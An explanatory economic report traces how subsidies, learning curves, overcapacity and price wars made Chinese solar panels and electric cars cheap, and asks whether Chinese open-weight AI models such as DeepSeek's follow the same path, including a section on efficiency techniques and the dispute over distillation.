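# China's solar panels and electric cars as a precedent for cheap Chinese AI models

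## The comparison, and solar panels as its first case (2000 to 2026)

Since about 2000, Chinese companies have come to make most of the world's solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and electric cars. Accounts of how they did it usually describe the same sequence. The state, often a city government, offers land, credit and tax relief to an industry it favors. Many firms enter at once, output grows fast and unit costs fall. Investment then outpaces demand and leaves overcapacity, meaning factories can make far more than buyers will take at a price that covers costs. The firms fight a price war, often selling below cost to win market share. They export what they cannot sell at home, and foreign rivals that cannot match their prices shrink or close.

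Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its low-cost language models in 2024 and 2025, writers such as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution have asked whether AI is on the same path. These are mostly open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained numerical values so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and developers who use a model on its provider's computers pay an API price, usually per million tokens. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, meaning chips and data-center capacity. American developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) have reason to fear commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable, buyers choose on price and profits shrink. Solar panels have already been through this, and their price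 record is long enough to check each step in the chain.

### German demand, Chinese factories

Solar panels and the market for them began outside China. Bell Laboratories in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon cell in 1954. In 2005, producers in countries such as Germany, Japan and the United States still accounted for 80% of global shipments of modules (finished panels), according to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies. Demand came from Europe. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels an above-market price for their electricity, known as a feed-in tariff. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, marks that law on its historical price chart as the trigger for what followed.

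City governments backed the Chinese firms that grew to meet this demand. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) cites Suntech, which grew up in Wuxi, near Shanghai, and LDK Solar, in the inland city of Xinyu, as cases of close cooperation between a firm and its city. From 2007 onwards, cities used subsidies, tax incentives, discounted land and cash investments to attract and keep manufacturers. They could do so because Chinese local governments control land and much else in their territory, and officials had reason to because their promotion depends partly on local growth. According to *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, published by the University of California research institute IGCC, the initiative at first came almost entirely from local governments rather than Beijing, and until the financial crisis they were building an export business. Chinese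 output grew by 76% a year between 2004 and 2013.

The crisis led European governments to cut their installation subsidies while Chinese capacity was still growing, and panel prices dropped. This first glut bankrupted Solyndra, a Californian maker, in 2011, the German cell maker Q-Cells in 2012, and the main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, the Chinese pioneer, in March 2013. The United States put duties on Chinese panels in 2012, and the European Union did so in 2013. The number of duties and import taxes in force on parts of the solar supply chain rose from one in 2011 to 16 by 2022, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. The duties shifted some production to Malaysia and Vietnam rather than back to the United States and Europe, and Chinese investment turned both countries into major panel exporters.

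A home market saved the industry. Beijing began to subsidize installations on a large scale, and by 2023 China was installing 217 gigawatts of panels a year, about as much as the rest of the world combined. Beijing also pressed for consolidation, with less success. *Exploiting the implementation gap*, a study of the wind and solar industries, documents how local governments kept protecting their own manufacturers even when central policy favored mergers and closures. The IEA estimates that China invested over $50 billion in new solar supply capacity between 2011 and 2022, ten times as much as Europe.

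### The experience curve

All this building had an effect on cost that engineers had seen before. In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright described what economists now call the experience curve: unit cost falls by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. As a formula,

$$P = P_0 \times (Q/Q_0)^{-b}$$

where $Q$ is everything the industry has ever made, $P$ is the price at that point, $P_0$ and $Q_0$ are the starting values, and $b$ sets how steep the fall is. Doubling $Q$ multiplies the price by $2^{-b}$, so the share that comes off with each doubling, the learning rate, is $1 - 2^{-b}$.

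At a learning rate of 20%, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.32, one doubling of total output leaves 80% of the original cost and two leave 64%. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, leave 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An industry that has made very little can double its total in months. Later doublings need enormous factories, so a country willing to overbuild can move down the curve faster than one that waits for orders.

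Estimates of solar's actual rate vary. Our World in Data, a research publication at Oxford, gives 20%, while ITRPV (2026), the industry's own technology roadmap, calculates 26% for 1976 to 2025, and Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives 26.7%. In 2019 dollars, a module cost $106.09 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed 578,553 megawatts, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. Capacity doubled almost 21 times over that period, and the price fell by an average of about 24% with each doubling. At exactly 20%, the 2019 price would have been about a dollar. By the end of 2025, modules sold for roughly nine cents a watt, as PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports.

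These figures track prices, which include the maker's margin, and that margin can be negative. ITRPV's learning rate rose from 24.9% to 26% over two editions, during years when many Chinese firms sold below cost. Some of the apparent learning therefore probably reflects losses borne by shareholders rather than lower production costs.

### How much the subsidies did

Cheap panels and generous subsidies arrived together, so the timing alone doesn't show how far one caused the other. To estimate this, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used the fact that most Chinese cities never subsidized solar. They searched the solar regulations in a legal database and found 78 city subsidies up to 2020 that stated an amount of money, in 43 of 358 cities. Sixty-one of these paid for installing panels, 27 for producing them and 12 for innovation, and some covered more than one. Hefei, for example, covered 12%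 of the cost of a new production line. They then used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares each subsidizing city with a blend of cities that never subsidized, weighted to follow the same path as the real city before the policy began. They attribute the gap that opens afterwards to the subsidy.

Subsidies raised patent filings by a city's solar firms by about 64%, from 13.1 a year to 21.5. The number of solar firms rose by 21% and their combined revenue by about 371 million yuan a year, and the effects were still visible 13 years later. Nearly all of these gains came from paying manufacturers. Production subsidies more than doubled patenting, and it nearly tripled in cities that also subsidized innovation. Installation subsidies had no detectable effect on patents, firm numbers, revenue or exports. This makes sense because a city that pays its residents to install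 panels cannot stop them from buying panels made elsewhere.

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested two objections to this result. The first is that subsidies might increase patent filings without increasing invention, because Chinese patents are cheap to file. But the result holds when they weight patents by later citations, and it disappears for design patents, the least valuable kind. The second is that subsidized cities merely took business from their neighbors. In slides from July 2026, they report that patents and revenue also rose in cities adjacent to a subsidizing one, so the spillovers outweighed any business those cities lost.

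The paper extends its city-level analysis to the whole country with an economic model of the industry, run for 2006 to 2020 with and without the subsidies. In the model, prices fall by 50% with the subsidies and by 25% without them. The paper therefore attributes about half of the fall in solar prices to local policy, along with 45% of the growth in innovation and 38% of the growth in revenue.

Half of the modelled price fall is much less than half of the real one. Real module prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, while prices in the model only halve. An assumption about pricing may explain part of the gap. Every solar firm in the model charges a constant markup of 25% over its marginal cost, so price wars cannot happen, and both scenarios leave out any price cuts that came from fierce competition. They also leave out feed-in tariffs as a separate cause, since the model treats the rest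 of the world as a single export market that buys more over time.

The OECD approaches the question through firms' accounts. Of the 15 industrial sectors in its subsidy database, solar cells and modules were the most heavily subsidized between 2005 and 2024, at nearly 3.2% of revenue against an average of 0.9%, and firms in China received by far the most. The OECD argues that innovation and economies of scale cannot fully explain the price decline, and that subsidized overcapacity pushed prices down further. Chinese researchers dispute how it counts subsidies. In Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, they point out that below-market loans make up two-thirds of the OECD's figure for Chinese firms across all sectors. Without those loans, they say, Chinese manufacturers got no more help than anyone else. That is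 a fair point about measurement, but cheap loans still let loss-making factories stay open.

Either way, subsidies worth a few percent of revenue are too small to explain China's cost advantage. In 2022 the IEA found that making panels in China cost 10% less than in India, 20% less than in the United States and 35% less than in Europe. Energy and labor account for 65% of the gap in wafers and polysilicon, the early stages of production, according to the IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks*. Some of the electricity is cheap because of policy, as the provinces that make most of the polysilicon run on coal power at favorable government tariffs. The most likely explanation is that subsidies led so many firms to enter and keep building through bad years, while scale, cheap power and competition account for most of the cost advantage.

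### Four-fifths of the market, at a loss

A panel begins as polysilicon, a highly purified form of silicon. Manufacturers cast it into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, turn the wafers into cells and assemble the cells into modules. By 2022 China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at each stage. In 2024 it supplied 80% of the world's modules and 90% of its wafers and polysilicon, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*. The agency expects those shares to fall only modestly by 2030, to just over 70% and just over 80% respectively. OECD producers' share of module shipments fell from 80% in 2005 to less than 10% by 2023.

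China's dominance has not brought the power over prices that it normally would, because dozens of separate firms do the selling. TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*, using industry association data, reports that the five largest manufacturers together hold 48.2% of the market and that the top ten's share recently slipped by two percentage points to 64.3%.

The second glut began much as the first had. China's 2020 pledge to cap and then neutralize its carbon emissions prompted local governments to offer the industry generous land, tax and financing incentives, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024. Polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a ton to 65,000 in 2023, then by another 40%. Global wafer capacity still grew by 43% in 2024, the year after the crash began, to 1,395 gigawatts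 a year, all but 46 of them in China, while actual production was 804 gigawatts, according to pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025). The ten largest manufacturers lost $4.5 billion that year. In the first ten months of 2025, China exported 6% more modules and 91% more cells than a year earlier but earned 3.2% less from its solar exports overall, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon production has recorded its first decline in 12 years*.

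In 2026 the home market, which had rescued the industry a decade before, shrank. China installed 110.83 gigawatts in the first nine months, 53.9% less than in the same period of 2025, when developers put up panels at a record pace. 魏 (2026) reports in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that 19 of 22 listed companies in the main production chain lost money over those nine months, and that the 22 together lost 31.4 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion). Longi, one of the largest panel makers, has lost money for twelve quarters in a row, and its debts have climbed from 57% to 67% of its assets. 殷 (2026) adds up the reports of eight leading firms in *透视光伏行业三季报* and finds that they lost 27.7 billion yuan on sales of 256.6 billion, or nearly 11% of sales.

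The latest quarter was better for most of them. Jinko cut its loss from 1.73 billion yuan to 290 million, and Aiko, which sells a more efficient type of panel at a premium abroad, made a small profit. But Trina went from roughly breaking even to a loss of 1.67 billion. Module prices have stopped falling, Beijing is campaigning against price wars, and mandatory energy and efficiency standards due on January 1, 2027 should close some of the older plants. Polysilicon looks furthest from recovery. Daqo, a large producer, went back to selling below its production cost in the second quarter (Norman, 2026, *Daqo New Energy narrows Q2 losses, resumes sales below cost*). China's polysilicon plants were expected to run at only about 35% of capacity in October, according to industry figures in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (陆, 2026).

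Profits in Chinese solar come mostly from related products rather than the panels themselves. Of the 99 listed companies that 魏 counts in the sector, 43 lost a combined 37.1 billion yuan in the nine months, and the other 56 made a combined profit of 36.1 billion. The most profitable was Sungrow, which makes inverters, the devices that convert a panel's current for use on the grid. None of the leading panel makers, the firms that won the world market, made a profit over the period.

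## Batteries and electric cars: BYD, the price war and exports (2009 to 2026)

China's solar manufacturers grew on foreign demand and later needed a home market to rescue them, while its electric car makers grew at home first. Beijing spent more than a decade creating buyers at home, and as late as 2020 China exported few electric cars, mainly to Bangladesh and India, according to CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024). By 2026 BYD, the largest maker, was selling fewer cars at home, and all its growth came from abroad. Chinese sales figures for electric cars usually include plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine as well as a battery that charges from the grid.

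### How policy created a market

In January 2009 the central government launched a pilot scheme called Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles. It paid cities to put electric and hybrid vehicles into public fleets, mostly buses and taxis, and eventually covered 25 cities. In 2010 the government extended the subsidies to private buyers in a few cities, at up to 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) for a battery-electric car. It later extended them to the whole country.

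*Foul Play?* (Bickenbach, Dohse and colleagues, 2024) points out that the government paid these subsidies to the manufacturer rather than the buyer, and only for cars built in China. By contrast, residents could spend the cities' solar installation subsidies on panels from anywhere.

Paying manufacturers per vehicle also invited fraud. In 2016 the finance ministry inspected 90 companies and named five bus makers that had improperly claimed about 1 billion yuan. One of them, Gemsea in Suzhou, had claimed for more than a thousand vehicles it hadn't finished building. Beijing punished the five firms, cut subsidy rates and set stricter technical conditions for receiving subsidies.

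Another condition of the subsidy had larger consequences. From January 2016 to June 2019, a car qualified only if its battery came from a government-approved supplier, and every approved supplier was Chinese. This shut out Samsung and LG of South Korea, which had just opened battery plants in China. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) finds that the share of electric models sold in China with Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. Outside China, the share rose from almost nothing to 4% over the same period, then to 11% in 2020.

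As the subsidies fell, Beijing shifted part of the cost onto makers of petrol cars. A rule that took effect in 2019 required larger carmakers to earn credits for electric cars equal to 10% of their conventional output, rising to 12% in 2020. A long-range electric car earned several credits, so a carmaker could comply by making fewer than one electric car for every ten conventional ones. Companies that fell short had to buy credits from those with a surplus, such as BYD and Tesla.

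Tesla came to Shanghai because China had stopped requiring foreign makers of electric cars to work through a joint venture. It opened a wholly owned factory there at the end of 2019 and replaced most of its imported parts with local ones within about two years. Its suppliers had to meet Tesla's standards at high volume, and they could then sell similar parts to its Chinese rivals. Tesla also received Chinese subsidies of about €0.4 billion for some 250,000 cars in 2022, which made it the second-largest recipient after BYD in figures from Bickenbach and colleagues at the Kiel Institute.

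The timing of the policies also helped. Mazzocco (2023) argued in testimony to a US congressional commission that they coincided with advances in batteries, and that many established carmakers dismissed electric cars until recently. Subsidies for petrol cars would have set Chinese firms against rivals with decades of experience in engines, whereas all carmakers were fairly new to electric cars.

### What the support was worth

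Scott Kennedy of CSIS made the most widely cited estimate of government support for the sector, $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, and breaks it down in *China's EV Sector*. Exemption from the 10% sales tax on cars accounts for $117.6 billion and buyers' rebates for $65.7 billion, so about four-fifths of the total lowered the price that buyers paid. The rest was $25 billion for research, $18 billion for government purchases of electric vehicles and $4.5 billion for infrastructure, mainly chargers.

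The tax exemption is the largest item and the least certain. CSIS estimates that it cost $39.6 billion in 2023, but China's tax authority reported $17.2 billion. CSIS's estimate is higher probably in part because it assumes an average passenger car price of 250,000 yuan, which is high for a market full of small, cheap models. The tax authority has published figures only for 2022 and 2023, and using them for those years would lower the 15-year total to about $191 billion.

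But the estimate leaves out cheap land, electricity and credit, local governments' stakes in carmakers, and all support for battery makers and mines. CATL, the largest battery maker, reported $809 million in subsidies in 2023 alone. Kennedy considers the $230.9 billion estimate conservative because of these omissions. Support per vehicle nevertheless fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, less than the $7,500 tax credit then available to American buyers.

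Bickenbach and colleagues, at Germany's Kiel Institute, used company accounts instead. The direct government subsidies that BYD disclosed in its annual reports rose from about €0.2 billion in 2020 (1.1% of revenue) to €2.1 billion in 2022 (3.5%). These figures exclude cheap loans, subsidized inputs and purchase subsidies, which brought BYD another €1.6 billion in 2022 for about 1.4 million vehicles. GAC, another large Chinese carmaker, received only €0.1 billion in direct subsidies that year, so BYD's figure doesn't represent the whole industry.

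Kennedy doubts that the long-running subsidies were part of a plan to dominate the industry. He thinks the system supports too many firms for too long, and notes that about 200 electric-car producers were still operating in 2024, very few of them profitable. Xing, Liu and Zhang give competition more weight, attributing China's rise to policy combined with intense rivalry and a dense domestic supply chain. These accounts are compatible, since the subsidies helped bring in the firms that then competed so hard.

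### How much batteries cheapened with practice

The battery has fallen in cost more than any other part of an electric car. Lithium-ion cells cost about $9,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 1991 and $78 in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* (2026), so the cells in a standard electric car now cost around $5,000. Barwick and colleagues studied how much of the recent decline came from learning by doing, the savings a company makes from having already produced a lot. With practice, engineers adjust hundreds of settings and throw away fewer faulty cells. Tesla and Panasonic's Nevada factory scrapped 80 to 90% of its output at first and took years to reduce that to 15%.

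Battery companies keep their costs secret, so the researchers worked backward from the price of each car. They used sales data from 13 countries for 2013 to 2020, which cover about 95% of the world market, and divided the price before subsidies into four parts:

$$p = c_b + c_v + m_b + m_v$$

Here $c_b$ is the cost of making the battery, $c_v$ the cost of the rest of the car, $m_b$ the battery supplier's markup and $m_v$ the carmaker's. Buyers' response to prices shows how large a markup the carmaker can charge. A model of bargaining between carmakers and suppliers gives the battery markup, and features such as size and horsepower predict the cost of the rest of the car. Subtracting these three amounts from the car's price leaves the battery cost.

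Suppliers that are efficient for other reasons also sell more, so a simple comparison of cost with experience would still be misleading. The study therefore uses differences in experience that came from government policy. Some suppliers happened to sell into countries with generous subsidies, and China's approved list gave Chinese suppliers a sudden increase in orders. These firms' costs fell faster than their rivals', as would be expected if experience lowers costs.

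Barwick and colleagues estimated in the first version of their paper, from January 2025, that battery costs fall by 7.5% each time a supplier doubles its total output. The revised version raises this to 9.2%. Learning explains 42% of the fall in battery costs over the period and industry-wide technical progress another 34%, according to *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center. At 9.2%, ten doublings leave 38% of the original cost, compared with 11% at solar's rate of 20%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the solar rate includes everything that made panels cheaper as output grew, while the battery rate covers only the effect of a supplier's own experience.

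Learning also made subsidies more effective. In the model, subsidies alone raise electric car sales in the 13 countries by 28%, learning alone by 95%, and the two together by 204%. Each subsidized sale gave a supplier more practice, which made the next car cheaper and easier to sell. China kept about 93% of the benefits of its subsidies because it imported few electric cars and bought most batteries at home.

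The approved-battery list also made cars more expensive for Chinese buyers while domestic suppliers caught up, and it cost other countries an estimated $7.64 billion, according to the study's revised version. According to the study, the list would have harmed China too if China had introduced it five years later, when there was less left to learn.

### BYD

Wang Chuanfu, a chemist, founded BYD in Shenzhen in 1995 to make rechargeable batteries, and the company soon supplied phone makers such as Motorola and Nokia. In 2003 it bought a small state-owned carmaker in Xi'an. BYD launched a plug-in hybrid in 2008 and stopped making purely petrol cars in 2022.

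BYD kept costs down through its choice of battery. Most Western carmakers preferred cells with nickel, manganese and cobalt, which store more energy for their weight but need expensive metals. BYD favored lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which is cheaper and less likely to catch fire. Its Blade battery, introduced in 2020, packs long, thin LFP cells closely together to make up for some of the lost energy density. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026) credits the Blade with ranges of 500 to 600 kilometers. LFP's share of the global market rose from 6% in 2020 to 40% in 2023.

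BYD also makes its own motors, power chips and many other parts. In 2023 the Swiss bank UBS took apart a BYD Seal sedan and found that BYD had made about three-quarters of its components. The bank estimated that this gave BYD a cost advantage of around 25% over established Western carmakers. Cheap cells have the greatest effect in small cars. The basic version of BYD's Seagull has a battery of about 30 kilowatt-hours, so at the average price of $78 per kilowatt-hour its cells would cost roughly $2,300.

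The drawback of making batteries in-house is that BYD has to pay for its battery plants even when sales slow, while a carmaker that buys batteries can order fewer. That gives BYD a strong reason to cut prices to keep up volume.

### The price war

Tesla started the price war by cutting its Chinese prices in October 2022 and again in January 2023, the second time by 6 to 13.5%. Dozens of brands followed. In February 2024 BYD relaunched its Qin Plus hybrid sedan at 79,800 yuan, 20% below the previous version and cheaper than many comparable petrol cars. On May 23, 2025, BYD discounted 22 models by up to 34%, which lowered the Seagull's price from 69,800 yuan to 55,800, or about $7,800.

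The industry had far more capacity than it needed. China's car factories ran at about 72% of capacity in 2024 by the official measure, which also covers petrol cars and trucks. CSIS, citing the IEA, reports that China produced less than 40% of the battery cells it could have in 2023, and that its capacity to make cathode and anode materials was almost four and nine times, respectively, what all the world's electric cars required.

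Carmakers financed part of the discounts by taking months to pay their suppliers. Financial analysts calculated that BYD took an average of 275 days to pay suppliers in 2023, although the company reported 127 days for 2024. Some dealers registered new cars as sold and then offered them as used cars with no mileage, which helped manufacturers meet sales targets and lowered prices further.

### The campaign against involution

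Chinese officials call this kind of competition involution (*neijuan*), meaning that everyone works harder without earning more. They had criticized it since 2024, and BYD's price cuts in May 2025 prompted a campaign against it. The industry ministry summoned carmakers, and in June seventeen of them, including BYD, promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. In July Xi Jinping chaired a meeting that called for action against disorderly low-price competition. A revised competition law took effect that October and barred large companies from using their power to delay payments to small ones. In December the market regulator proposed rules against selling cars below cost.

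By late 2026 the price war was cooling and parts suppliers' margins were under less pressure, according to Shu (2026), in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*. But the auto industry's profits continued to fall. They were down 22.8% in the first nine months of 2026, while revenue rose by 2.6% and costs by 3.8%, according to official statistics in Zhou (2026), in *Why Is It Becoming Harder to Make a Profit*. Chinese industrial profits as a whole rose by 15.5% over the same period, according to Gasgoo's *Where Did the Auto Industry's Profits Go?* (2026). The auto industry's profit margin was 3.3%, and its September margin of 1.4% was the lowest for any month on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry*.

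These numbers suggest that the squeeze now comes as much from costs and weak demand as from discounts. Ren (2026), in *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers’ profit margins, price war plans*, reports that a 100,000-yuan car earned its maker just 1,500 yuan in July, which left little room for further price cuts. Buyers also lost half of their sales tax exemption at the start of the year. *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that retail sales in the first eleven days of October were 24% lower than a year before, and it still describes a price war in progress. The campaign can discourage large discounts, but carmakers still have surplus factories, which make discounts tempting.

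### Exports and the tariffs that met them

Weak sales at home pushed carmakers abroad. *比亚迪重回月销50万辆！海外大涨、纯电领跑* (周, 2026) reports that BYD sold 4.12 million vehicles in the first eleven months of 2026, 1.4% fewer than a year earlier. Overseas sales rose by 83% to 1.68 million, or 41% of the total, compared with about 10% in 2024. Sales in China therefore fell by about a quarter. Wang blamed the weak start to the year on a shortage of BYD's new battery, according to *营收超5663亿元！比亚迪前三季度净利润约223.45亿元，海外市场销量同比增长91%* (李, 2026). November was BYD's best month of the year, with 500,170 vehicles sold, including 172,834 abroad.

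Unlike the leading solar manufacturers, BYD makes money. Its third-quarter profit rose by 28% to 10 billion yuan, while its profit for the first nine months fell by 4.2% to 22.3 billion (about $3.3 billion). The nine-month figure is about 7,100 yuan per vehicle, even with the profits of its electronics business included. Currency losses explain much of the decline, and gross margin improved to 18.5%, according to *比亚迪Q3归属净利润录得100.19亿元，同比增长28.08%* (葛, 2026). But inventory had grown by 60% since January to 221.6 billion yuan, which BYD attributes mainly to its expansion overseas.

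Chinese carmakers' success abroad depended heavily on trade policy. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100% in 2024, when it imported hardly any. CSIS concludes that Washington did not base the rate on an estimate of Chinese subsidies, and probably chose it to deter exporters from trying at all. Even at double its price, a Seagull would have cost less than almost any new car in America, before shipping and the changes needed to meet US safety rules. The US ban on cars with Chinese software for internet connections or automated driving, which applies from model year 2027, therefore matters as much as the tariff. Together, these rules have kept Chinese brands out of the American car market almost completely. Governments can enforce them because every car has to pass through customs and be registered before anyone may drive it, while a downloaded AI model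 goes through neither check.

Governments can lower such barriers quickly. Canada matched the American 100% tariff in October 2024, but in January 2026 it agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at 6.1%, in return for lower Chinese duties on Canadian farm goods such as canola. The quota still limits Chinese makers' share of the Canadian market.

The European Union tried to slow imports rather than stop them. In October 2024 it added duties of 7.8% to 35.3% to its usual 10%, depending on how much subsidy it judged each company had received. Tesla's Shanghai-built cars got the lowest rate, BYD got 17%, and the state-owned carmaker SAIC got the highest. The duties covered only battery-electric cars, so Chinese companies could send hybrids instead. The European Commission found that hybrid imports from all countries had risen significantly since 2023, and on December 1, 2026,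 it introduced quotas and barred imports above them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU imposes hybrid car import quotas, warning of 'serious injury' to industry* (2026). China received the largest quota, about 192,000 cars over 200 days, equivalent to 350,000 a year, as Yicai Global's *China Secures EU's Biggest Hybrid Car Import Quota* reports. Beijing had accepted limits on its hybrid exports in talks that October.

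Chinese carmakers have responded by building cars inside the countries that restrict imports. BYD has a factory in Brazil and plans to open one in Hungary before the end of 2026. It also plans to buy the Ineos car plant in Hambach, France, according to 凤凰网's *比亚迪11月全球销量500170辆 海外大涨31%连涨7个月* (2026). Cars assembled at these European plants will not count against the import quota, but BYD will have to use European labor and energy and will lose some of the cost advantages it has in China.

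## DeepSeek and the first versions of the comparison (2024 to 2026)

A price war among Chinese AI developers began in May 2024, a year and a half after Tesla started one among carmakers in China. That month DeepSeek, which had begun as a hedge fund's side project, released its V2 model. V2 was of a type that needs little computing for its size, and according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), it was the strongest open-weight model of that type at the time. By the end of the month, several of China's largest technology companies were selling access to their own models for almost nothing.

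On May 15 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its Doubao Pro model at 0.8 yuan (about $0.11) per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. ByteDance claimed this was 99% below the industry average, as Lim (2024) reports in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*. On May 21 Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens. About four hours later Baidu made two of its smaller models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. The speech software company iFlytek cut its price the next day, but the new price of 21 yuan per million tokens was still 26 times ByteDance's.

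The larger companies, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, cut model prices to win customers for their cloud computing services, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese tech giants bet big on AI to boost cloud business* (2024). Lim compared the cuts with the price war in electric cars, eight months before DeepSeek alarmed Western investors. The tactic was the same, but a carmaker that sells below cost loses money on its main product, while a cloud company can make up its losses on models by selling more computing.

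### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours of chip time multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips made for the Chinese market, and the main stage of training took less than two months.

The report says that this total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The calculation includes only rented chip time, so it also leaves out salaries, data and the price of buying a cluster. It omits the cost of training the DeepSeek R1 model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with the finished method, but a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent developing that method.

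DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model works through a problem in steps before answering, and it rivaled OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models of this kind. Anyone could download it for free, as Goldman (2025) reported in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*. On January 27 Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2025), because a good model that needed so few chips cast doubt on how many Nvidia would sell.

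The comparison with cars reached a wider audience the next day. George (2025), in *China's DeepSeek AI Left America Stunned. The EV Race Is No Different*, wrote that news stories about DeepSeek would read much the same if carmakers' names were swapped in. He attributed the carmakers' success to government investment in batteries, intense competition at home and a focus on software. He mainly compared how badly Americans had underestimated each industry, and made no forecast about AI profits.

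### Why the models cost less to run

Chinese models remained much cheaper than American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was priced at $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at $4.81, although both scored the same on an independent capability index. As with solar panels, a gap in prices doesn't measure the gap in producers' costs, but Chinese developers have published several techniques that reduce the computing needed for each token.

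V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. In a conventional model, every token passes through all of them. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. A small component called the router scores how well the token matches each of 256 experts and selects the best eight. In simplified form, each such layer computes

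$$h = u + S(u) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i E_i(u)$$

where $u$ is the token's representation as it enters the layer, $S$ is a shared expert that processes every token, $T$ is the set of eight selected experts, $E_i(u)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight it receives. The eight weights add up to one.

The model uses only 37 billion parameters, about one in 18, to process each token, which reduces the computation roughly in proportion. The operator still needs enough memory to keep every expert loaded, because the next token may need any of them. The design therefore suits companies that serve many users at once. It works badly if the router sends most tokens to the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek prevents this by adding a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering the adjustment when the expert receives too many tokens and raising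 it when the expert receives too few.

Long texts are also expensive because, in a step called attention, a model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, $L$. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a shortcut called sparse attention. A scoring component ranks the earlier tokens by relevance, and the model applies full attention only to the top 2,048. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest that V3.2 was trained on, those are one in 64 of the earlier tokens. The main part of the work then grows in proportion to $2{,}048 \times L$ instead of $L^2$. The scoring component still has to check every earlier token, but it needs far less computing than full attention. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with its previous model.

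Developers can also store the parameters less precisely. In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model of V3's size needs about 1,340 gigabytes of memory. An 8-bit format halves that, and a 4-bit format halves it again, to about 336 gigabytes. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in an 8-bit format, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run in a 4-bit one. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Chan (2026) notes that some researchers have found that very low precision makes models worse.

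In Chan's account, Chinese developers concentrated on efficiency largely because US export controls and a lack of capital left them with fewer chips. Efficiency hasn't fully made up for the chip shortage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that closed models appeared to be pulling further ahead of open ones in late 2025, and attributes this partly to open developers using too little computing power in the later stages of training.

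These savings are also easier to copy than those a battery supplier gains from its own experience. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and it didn't invent the mixture-of-experts design. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in 2023, and Luong writes that the design is now standard in frontier models. American companies can therefore use the same techniques to lower their costs.

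### The dispute over distillation

Some American critics offer another explanation for the low prices: distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to improve V3, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. According to Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open vs. closed* (2026), some commentators think Chinese companies could only have achieved such good performance at such low cost through distillation.

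Chan wants the US government to help prevent these campaigns, but in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026), he calls distillation "only a partial factor" in China's progress. He argues that it can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies' technical reports describe real innovations, which American researchers recognize. In *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (July 2026), an episode of his Brookings podcast, he added that the gap between Moonshot's newly released Kimi K3 and the best American models was too narrow for distillation alone to explain.

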